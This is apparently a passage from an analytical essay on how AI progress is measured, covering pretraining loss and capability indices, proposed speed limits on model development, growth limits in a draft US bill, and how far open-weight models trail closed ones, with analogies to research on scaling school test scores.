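A unit of loss has a fixed meaning. A fall of 0.1 saves about 0.14 bits per token when the model compresses a text, whether loss started at 0.9 or at 0.7. But equal falls in loss need not be equal gains in capability, because loss is an average that weights every token equally, however hard it was to predict.

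Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and predicting one of them requires difficult reasoning. A model that learns to do the reasoning might raise its probability for that token from 1% to 90%, which lowers the average loss by ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045. Another model might improve only on 100 easy tokens, raising its probability for each from 80% to 84%. That lowers the average loss by 0.0049, slightly more than the new reasoning skill does.

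### Converting loss to compute

One way to give a fall in loss a more practical meaning is to ask how much computation it would take. With a fixed training method, researchers usually find that loss follows a curve of the form

loss = F + k × compute^(−a)

where F is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and a are positive constants. Solving for compute gives

compute = (k/(loss − F))^(1/a)

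As loss approaches its floor, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. Recent progress therefore looks faster when converted to compute than when measured in loss.

The table shows how much, using METR's two slopes and round numbers close to OpenAI's series, in which loss falls from 0.95 to 0.88 before the break and from 0.88 to 0.76 after it. The floor is unknown, but it must be below 0.68 for models to pass through Pachocki's window.

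| Progress measured in | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.5 |
| Log-perplexity (loss) | 7.1 |
| Logarithm of compute, floor at 0 | 7.9 |
| Logarithm of compute, floor at 0.5 | 9.3 |
| Logarithm of compute, floor at 0.6 | 10.4 |
| Compute itself, floor at 0 and a = 0.05 | 94 |

Right at the break, the ratio is 7.1 on all of these scales, as it must be under any smooth rescaling. The rows differ because they average over ranges of loss in which a unit is worth different amounts. The logarithmic rows best match Anthropic's example of doubled progress, which treats equal multiples of effective compute as equal steps. The last row treats each additional operation as an equal step, which makes almost any trend look explosive.

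This table shows the compute a single fixed method would have needed, not what OpenAI spent. OpenAI's methods improved over those years, and its training runs may also have grown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

### Was the earlier period a standstill?

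A sevenfold speed-up might also reflect an unusually slow earlier period. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated and then ran several larger training runs with computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

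The losses are consistent with a standstill. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 in March 2023, and o3's was still about 0.90 two years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with improvement resuming from GPT-5.3. The whole fall in the example above, from 0.95 to 0.76, averages 0.048 a year, and the pace since February 2026 is only about three times that.

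According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account of OpenAI, but OpenAI's earlier plateau can't explain Anthropic's apparent speedup. The most likely explanation is a real acceleration, smaller than OpenAI's figures alone suggest, plus some catching up at OpenAI.

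Any cap on speed is hard to apply to a developer that is catching up, because the result depends on the averaging period. Under a cap of 0.05 a year, the example developer would stay within the limit if the regulator averaged over the whole period of almost four years, but would be at three times the limit if the regulator looked only at the months since February 2026. A short averaging period penalizes companies for catching up, while a long one lets them save up unused progress and release it all at once.

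### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki's proposal covers only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December and explained that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan illustrates the gap with pairs of models that have similar losses but very different AECI scores. The table uses the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage.

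| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Rank by loss | Rank by AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 1 | 3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2 | 1 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 3 (tied) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 3 (tied) | 4 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so no rescaling that preserves the order of the losses and the AECI scores can make the two measures agree. Uneven spacing could explain the discrepancy between GPT-4o and o3, which are 22 points apart on the index with almost the same loss. Loss might be extremely compressed around 0.90, so that a fall of 0.002 there is a large gain.

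Limits on loss and on AECI would have restricted different models. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while an AECI limit of 140 would have stopped o3 and o1 and allowed GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also show a gap between loss and capability, with nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

METR offers a possible explanation in a research note, which has had less review than its full reports. It suggests that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to work through a problem in steps. A developer who improves the use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss much. This could also explain why METR found no break in the ECI or in its own capability index when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. If capability has at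 least these two components, a single score depends on how much weight each one gets.

A regulator can avoid setting an exchange rate between loss and index score by limiting each separately and restricting any model that crosses either limit, say a loss below 0.70 or an index score above 190. This rule uses only the order of models on each measure. A weighted average would also require someone to decide how many index points a 0.01 fall in loss is worth. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives about 4 points, while comparing GPT-4o with o3 gives about 110.

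OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on this than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki's limits would use "other measurements" as well as perplexity. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track AI systems' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

### What developers would do under a limit

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may carry greater risks, and that training choices and the evaluation format can change the measured value. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a concern from Anthropic's reply that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models. Because a limit on level does not restrict the size of the next step, they might advance very quickly when the limit rises,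 as gw thinks OpenAI did after its standstill.

Developers could also manipulate the score deliberately. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely make a model's perplexity worse while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. In the invented text of 1,000 tokens, a developer could cancel the new reasoning skill's effect on loss by making the model slightly worse at easy tokens. Davidmanheim replies that pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless someone sabotages it on purpose. But a binding limit would give developers a reason to sabotage it, so outside evaluators would need access to the training process as well as the final number.

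Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power. Compute can be counted in operations, so it has an uncontroversial unit and a true zero. But the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps rising. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains, and most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. A cap at that figure would not have restricted them. Measuring compute in equal units therefore doesn't provide equal units of capability, though a compute cap is much easier to measure and enforce.

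### Growth limits in the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of AI safety legislation on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the resulting discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, with two other bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of the other two, the MONITOR Act, would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

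Powers to approve or block a model apply to one model at a time and don't require a unit of capability. An evaluator can find that a model helps people build weapons without knowing how many points separate it from its predecessor. The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Congress or the regulator would have to decide what counts as growth, and that choice would largely determine which developments the law restrains.

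The effect of a growth limit depends on which score it uses. In the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by about 0.002 while the AECI rose by 22 points. Even a very strict limit on how fast loss could fall would have had no effect, while a limit of 15 index points a year would have delayed o3. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast, so a limit at the old rate would have been a tight constraint. The ECI had no matching break in its trend, so a limit at its old rate would have had less effect.

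A percentage limit would be worse, although laws often use percentages. Suppose a developer's best model scores 174 on the public index and the law allows 10% growth a year. The developer's best score could then rise by 17 points. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same model would score about 3.66, and a 10% increase would equal only 9 points on the public index. The law would be about twice as strict on the original scale because the two scales have different zero points.

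The choice is harder because most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. In that time, the record would rise from 174 to 195 at 14 points a year, or to about 214 at the pace of mid-2026. OpenAI's loss would fall by 0.23 at the recent rate, far past the 0.68–0.70 window. Legislators would be choosing a permitted speed for a range in which nobody yet knows how much difference a point or a 0.01 fall in loss makes.

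A growth limit would therefore be easier to defend if it named particular levels and a minimum time between them. For instance, a developer might have to wait a year after reaching one agreed level before going beyond the next. Changing the spacing between scores on the index would not affect the rule, provided the regulator converted the levels to match. The regulator would still have to choose the levels, but could justify each by what models at that level can do, instead of relying on a fixed number of points.

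### When the scale changes under a fixed limit

Even a limit on level can fail if its number stays fixed while the scale changes, which can happen whenever Epoch AI refits its index. If a refit increased the distance between the two anchor models by 5%, as in the earlier example of Claude Fable 5.2, a model at 190 would drop to 188.1. A law with a fixed limit of 190 would then allow almost two more points of progress, or about seven weeks at 14 points a year. If the distance shrank by 5%, a legal model at 189 would rise to 191 and become illegal without having changed.

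The error grows with the distance from the anchors. Under the same 5% change, the score of a model at 160 moves by half a point, while the score of one at 210 moves by almost three. This error would affect limits meant for future models the most.

Different versions of an index cause a similar problem. Anthropic's figure for o3 is 149, while Epoch AI's public figure is 147.1, so a limit of 148 would forbid o3 under Anthropic's version and allow it under Epoch AI's. Subtracting a constant doesn't reconcile them, because the two figures for o1, 142.5 and 142.7, are almost equal. A legal limit therefore has to name the index, its edition and who calculates it.

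Loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes shorter tokens spreads the same uncertainty over more of them, so the average loss per token falls. If GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 with one tokenizer, a model that predicted the same text equally well but split it into 30% more tokens would have a loss of 0.91/1.3, or 0.70. That model would appear to be in the window where OpenAI expects transformative capabilities.

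Davidmanheim points out that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. People at OpenAI replied that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet and that the adjustment isn't hard. The standard one is to report bits per character:

bits per character = (loss × tokens per character) / ln 2

At 0.25 tokens per character, a loss of 0.91 nats per token equals 0.33 bits per character. If the same text is split into 30% more tokens, a loss of 0.70 gives the same result.

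OpenAI's own series may also be distorted, because, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, the figures may not correct for the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the test code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 with the new tokenizer. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by 0.054 instead of 0.006, and the years before 2026 would look less flat. The same post mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The post's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

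The adjustment for tokens doesn't make companies' losses comparable if they test on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, and oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, not their levels. But a tokenizer that splits the same text into 30% more tokens lowers a company's losses and flattens its slope by the same factor. This factor cancels only in comparisons of ratios, such as each company's later slope divided by its earlier one. Differences in the text may not cancel even then, because one company's code may contain more of the passages on which models have recently improved.

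A common test set would help, but every developer would have to keep it out of its training data, which is hard once many people have copies. An independent evaluator could hold the test set and run the tests.

A law could make a numerical limit more robust by freezing one edition of an index, with its benchmarks and fitting procedure. The number would then keep its meaning, but the strongest models would soon get nearly everything right on the frozen tests. Alternatively, the law could define its limit by a reference model, for instance by restricting anything more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. The regulator would retest the reference model after each change of benchmarks, text or tokenizer and adjust the numerical limit to match. This method relies only on how the index ranks models, so it works as long as the change doesn't reverse the order of the models being compared. No reference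 model exists for a level that no model has reached, so the law would have to define that level another way, such as by success on a named set of tasks.

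## Are gaps between developers better stated in months than in points?

Many policy arguments about AI depend on how far one group of developers trails another. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that "near-frontier performance" is one reason American companies adopt them, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. The report deals mainly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or stop users from removing safeguards. If open-weight models are only slightly behind, anything the best closed models can do will soon be available to everyone.

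Reports give the AI gap between the United States and China in different units. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind overall and 5 to 10 percentage points behind on a coding benchmark, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

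### One gap, several sizes

In the invented example below, a follower trails a leader on an index. The fourth column gives the gap in the index's own points, and the fifth gives the same gap with each point above 140 counted as 1.5 points.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap, respaced | Months since the leader passed the follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 130 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
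| One year later | 158 | 150 | 8 | 12 | 6 |

The gap shrinks on the original index and grows on the respaced one. The lag stays at six months on both, because respacing doesn't change when the leader passed a given level. Months are also equal units with a true zero, so a three-month lag is half as long as a six-month lag.

The same ambiguity affects published figures. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of about 7 ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025, and by 8 points from January to May 2026. If the later models scored about 20 points higher than the earlier ones, those 8 points equal about 19 earlier points on the convex scale used above, so the gap more than doubled. On the concave scale, they equal about 3.5 earlier points, so the gap halved.

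Refitting the index can also change a gap in points. In October 2025, Epoch compared the 7-point gap to the distance from o3 to GPT-5, then about 6 points. By May 2026, o3 and GPT-5 were less than 3 points apart, while the time between their releases, under four months, had not changed. A refit can change a lag in months too, but only if it moves one model past another.

A percentage gap also depends on where the scale's zero is, so a figure such as "3 percent" means little unless the index is named.

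### Current estimates

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in time, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days (about three months) earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days (about six months) earlier.

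Raschka concludes that the Chinese and American open-weight leaders are about three months apart by this measure. Those three months are how long Anthropic took to get from one score to the other. To find how many months Ergo trails Chinese open-weight models, one would need to know when any of them first scored 323.

Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from three in its earlier study. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates it at six to seven months as of October 2026, using a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores behind this estimate in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in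 April). The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

Two government bodies have made their own measurements in months. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cybersecurity only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

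These estimates differ in date, subject and method, so the figures below compare how different testers placed the same two models. Some come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and those based on Artificial Analysis scores come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

| Lag at release, in months | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | Up to 2 (coding) | 2 |
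| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 6 | 8 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 | No estimate |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | 4 | 5 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | 7 | At least 7 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a shorter lag than GLM-5.2 in the Artificial Analysis row and a longer one in CAISI's, although both testers rank GLM-5.2 as the stronger model. Respacing can't explain these differences, because every lag in the table comes from matching a model to an earlier one of similar strength. The testers disagree about which earlier closed models were equally strong. The Artificial Analysis index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, while CAISI puts it level with GPT-5, from August 2025.

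Public benchmarks probably account for part of the difference, because developers can tune their models to them and test questions can leak into training data. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to the best American models in mathematics, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs into another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 on the private ones. The longer estimates therefore deserve more weight in predicting how open-weight models will do on unfamiliar work.

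### Choosing a date between releases

A leader's top score jumps when it releases a new model, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's scores. In the May 2026 edition of the ECI, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The table shows the lag under three ways of choosing the date to measure from.

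| Date counted from | Lag |
|---|---|
| Release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat | 8.4 months |
| Point on a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 months |
| Release of Gemini 3 Pro, which beat Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 months |

Raschka uses the last of these rules, which gives the shortest lag. The straight line assumes equal units only between two neighbouring scores. Drawing it on the convex or concave scale would move the date by about two days. The choice of rule affects the lag far more than the spacing of the units does.

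Uncertainty about the scores makes the date even less certain. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5, to 159.3, which is almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi. The true range of possible lags is narrower than this suggests, because errors in the index tend to move many models up or down together. Epoch therefore compared models within each of many random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This generous rule gave the average lag of four months. Requiring a higher published score would have given six months.

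The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Estimates made on release day, such as those in the table of two models, are therefore shorter than an average over all days under the same rule.

### What a lag leaves out

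Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't depend on the leading model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, but if it had scored 500, Kimi would still have been 93 days behind Fable 5.1's release. A lag measures the time since the leader reached the follower's level, so it can stay the same however much the leader has improved since.

AISI describes its estimated lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 to models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

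A defender preparing for tools like Mythos Preview needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match it. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and six months later, in October, the best open-weight model was still at 160. The lag in reaching 165 was therefore more than six months and still growing. The defender can't predict the final lag from either the five-point gap or the number of months elapsed so far.

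A slow leader distorts lags in the other direction. By OpenAI's published figures, pretraining loss fell by only 0.006 in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. A follower that made the same small improvement in a week would have cut its lag by almost 14 months. That figure would be correct, but it would reflect OpenAI's slow period more than the follower's progress.

The method also requires that the leader once scored at the follower's level on comparable tests. If the follower is ahead in some field, there is no date to look up. If the leader's old models were never run on the current tests, someone has to go back and run them. The research firm SemiAnalysis did this for closed models, using versions that their developers had kept available. It used different benchmarks for different periods because no fixed set can measure models from every period. Raschka notes that companies may have reached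 these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open-weight developers are further behind those companies than release dates suggest.

Extrapolating a lag is as risky as extrapolating a score, even though months are equal units. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag Raschka measured on a related index from the same company was 93 days.

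A lag also doesn't show how much the difference matters. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3, the model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. For a Firefox user, this ability matters more than the existence of a stronger closed model. The House committee warns in its foreword that cheap foreign technology spreads when its performance is good enough. Whether a model is good enough for a customer depends on its level of performance and price, so knowing that it lags by three months or twelve isn't enough to tell.

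### Converting points to months

An analyst who has only a gap in points can convert it to months by dividing it by the leader's average speed. Epoch's average gap of 8 points, at 14 points a year, comes to about seven months. Epoch's direct comparison gave four months, or six under the stricter rule. The division assumes that the leader crossed those points at its average speed, and spacing the points differently would change both the gap and the speed.

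CAISI's figures show how far off an estimate can be when a gap in points is converted to months by dividing it by a rate of progress. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5 scored about 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The leading score therefore rose about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and about 260 in the eleven weeks from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which put it 460 points behind GPT-5.5. That gap is 14 months at the first rate and four and a half at the second. Matching DeepSeek directly to GPT-5, the earlier model with about the same score, gives a little over eight months.

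CAISI matches DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5, which requires only the order of the scores. It also draws straight trend lines through the American and Chinese record-holders, and the horizontal distance between those lines depends on the spacing of the scores.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts in the other direction, from months to a ratio of task lengths. It estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months on METR's time horizon, and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings, which means closed models can do tasks 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2024, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The ratio has a clear meaning, but it is only as reliable as the assumed doubling time. Comparing the two groups' measured horizons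 directly would avoid the conversion.

### Compute as another horizontal measure

Besides time, analysts can compare the training compute that two developers needed to reach the same score. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to about a sixth of what it was, as training methods and data improve.

The calculation treats capability as the sum of two parts:

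C = k × log₁₀(compute) + q

Here k is the capability gained from ten times as much compute with fixed methods, and q is the contribution of the methods themselves. Models from one family, trained in similar ways at different sizes, provide an estimate of k. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of

yearly saving = 10^(Δq/k)

The three slopes that Ho and colleagues found for Llama models average k = 0.38. With that slope, a sixfold saving corresponds to a Δq of about 0.30, or 7 points on the public index.

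Part of this still holds if the levels are respaced. If better methods let developers reach every level with a sixth of the compute, that is true whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. The calculation needs equal units only where it uses a single k for all levels and where it divides a gain measured in one part of the scale by a slope measured in another. With Δq at 0.30, the slope for Llama 3.1 (0.28) gives a saving of about 12-fold, and the slope for Llama 2 (0.46) gives about 4.4-fold.

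The strongest Llama 3.1 model scored 128 on the public index, 22 points below GPT-5, so applying its family's slope to recent models assumes that the units stay equal over a wide range of scores. If the slope comes from models 20 points below those that supply the yearly gain, an estimate of sixfold on the published scale would become 63-fold on the convex scale and about twofold on the concave one.

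Comparing models with nearly equal scores avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.1 and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 122.9. Gemma used about a tenth of the compute and came out 15 months after GPT-4's first release, a sixfold reduction in compute per year. But DeepSeek-V3 slightly outscored the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute six months later, a reduction of about 55-fold per year. Single pairs reflect differences between companies as well as progress over time, and the compute figures for closed models are estimates by outsiders. A reliable average would need many such pairs at several score levels.

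The two horizontal measures can also put different developers ahead. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0, but Moonshot used about one-eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI. At a sixfold saving per year, six months of general progress would explain a factor of only about 2.4. Moonshot might have had better methods, or Epoch's compute estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, might be too high. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese models in general to capabilities extracted from American models. When a developer trains on a rival's outputs, its compute figure leaves out the compute the rival used to produce them.

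## How much rescaling should a conclusion have to withstand?

Almost any claim about the pace of progress would fail under some respacing of the index that preserves the order of scores, so a critic who shows only that such a respacing exists hasn't shown much. The critic also needs a reason to think the units might be that uneven. Researchers have debated this at length for school tests and happiness surveys, and analysts could apply their methods to AI indices.

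### A gap that may or may not have grown

In the 2000s, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt studied a national survey of American children who entered kindergarten in 1998. They found that the gap between Black and White children's reading scores grew from 0.40 standard deviations on entry to 0.75 in the spring of third grade.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, examined how much of this growth depended on the spacing of the scores. They searched a flexible family of order-preserving curves for the ones that made the gap grow least and most. They then repeated the search for a second survey, which used a different reading test.

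| Growth of the gap, kindergarten to third grade | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Scale with the least growth | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Scale with the most growth | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scale with the best predictions | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The extreme scales look odd. The scale that shows the least growth in the first survey places most third-graders close together and spreads out only the very high and very low scores. Bond and Lang reply that nobody knows how children's ability should be distributed, and that incomes and wealth are very unevenly distributed too. They still consider the range between the extremes too wide to be helpful.

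The last row of the table shows their first attempt to narrow it. They chose the curve that made early scores correlate best with later ones. In the first survey, this raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.62 and moved all the growth to the period after first grade. In the second, the correlation rose only from 0.32 to 0.35, yet the growth turned into a slight decline. Two scales can therefore predict later scores almost equally well and still show different trends, as the different link functions for AI benchmarks do.

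The first survey's original scale also had a more basic fault. *When Does Inequality Grow* (2020) cites a critique by von Hippel and Hamrock, who found that the scale's scores did not have equal intervals and did not line up properly from one grade to the next.

Comparing only the children's ranks doesn't solve the problem. Bond and Lang give the example of a test of three skills that children learn in order. Two Black children have mastered zero and two skills, and two White children have mastered one and two. A year later, each child has learned one more. Their ranks haven't changed, so a statistic based on ranks shows no change in the gap. But if the second skill is trivial, the gap has disappeared, and if only the second skill matters, a gap has appeared.

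### Tying scores to an outcome

Another way to choose a spacing is to tie scores to an outcome people care about. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. If children with one score completed 10.6 years on average and children with the next score completed 10.8, the step between the scores counts as 0.2 years.

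At first, the gap still seemed to grow. On a test of recognising words, it was 0.20 years of schooling in kindergarten and 0.60 in third grade. But a score that partly reflects luck predicts the future poorly, so children with high and low scores end up with more similar amounts of schooling than their scores suggest. This shrinks the gap by the factor

share of the real gap that remains = variance of real achievement ÷ (variance of real achievement + variance of noise)

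If half of the variance in scores is noise, a real gap of one year appears as half a year. Kindergarten tests were much noisier than later ones, so the early gaps had shrunk the most. Bond and Lang used each child's earlier test results to estimate the shrinkage factor, then divided the gaps by it. The corrected reading gap was 0.64 years in kindergarten and 0.68 in seventh grade, so the growth almost disappeared. In mathematics, the corrected gap was 1.24 years in kindergarten and 0.89 in seventh grade, a decline that could be due to chance.

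An analyst who ties an AI index to an outcome could make the same mistake. Scores for older models are less certain because they rest on fewer benchmark results. Without a correction, differences between older models would shrink more than differences between newer ones, making progress seem to speed up.

The choice of outcome also matters. When Bond and Lang used the logarithm of earnings instead of years of schooling, the gap still showed no growth but was notably larger. In an earlier paper, they describe the choice between wages and log wages as essentially a judgement about welfare. Tying a score to an outcome gives it a clear meaning, but someone still has to decide whether equal steps in that outcome are equally important.

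### Joining tests for different grades

American states that want to measure pupils' academic growth over several years have to put the tests for different grades on one scale. They often do this by giving neighbouring grades some of the same questions, much as shared benchmarks link old AI models to new ones.

*A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared such scales from 16 states. On average, reading scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations between third and fourth grade but by only 0.29 between seventh and eighth. In mathematics, the corresponding gains were 0.53 and 0.33. Growth slowed in 15 of the 16 states in reading and in 14 in mathematics.

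The size of the slowdown was much less consistent, and so was growth in any one year. Between fourth and fifth grade, for example, the change in reading scores ranged from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.67. The test features that Dadey and Briggs could identify, such as the season of testing and the statistical model behind the scale, explained little of the variation in reading.

The agreement between 16 states on the slowdown is weaker than it seems, because all of them used closely related statistical models. On a grade-equivalent scale, the median pupil's growth by definition doesn't slow. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* (2009) reports on eight scales built from the same Colorado pupils' answers. Growth slowed on all eight, but the pattern depended on how much the designers' choices had stretched or compressed each scale. According to the Center for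 Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability*, it is still open to debate whether such scales have equal units.

The choice of shared questions also affects how much growth a scale shows. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 in several ways. Pupils seemed to grow much more when the shared questions came from the higher grade than when they came from the lower one, and a mixture gave results in between.

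Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and found that the slope of their trend hardly changed, but random selections tend to contain similar mixtures of easy and hard benchmarks. An analyst could instead test an AI index by linking old and new models mainly through easy benchmarks, then mainly through hard ones, and comparing the trends.

### Reversing findings about happiness

Happiness surveys typically ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers number the answers and compare the averages of different groups. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that real data will probably never meet the conditions needed to rank two groups this way without further assumptions.

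A common further assumption is that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. This settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, one of the two kinds of curve used above for the convex and concave scales can reverse the order. If happiness X has mean μ and variance σ², the mean of e^(cX) is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), where a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. Setting the means of groups A and B equal gives

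c = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²)

Suppose A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while B has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Then c = 0.2/0.21 ≈ 0.95, and B has the higher average for any larger c.

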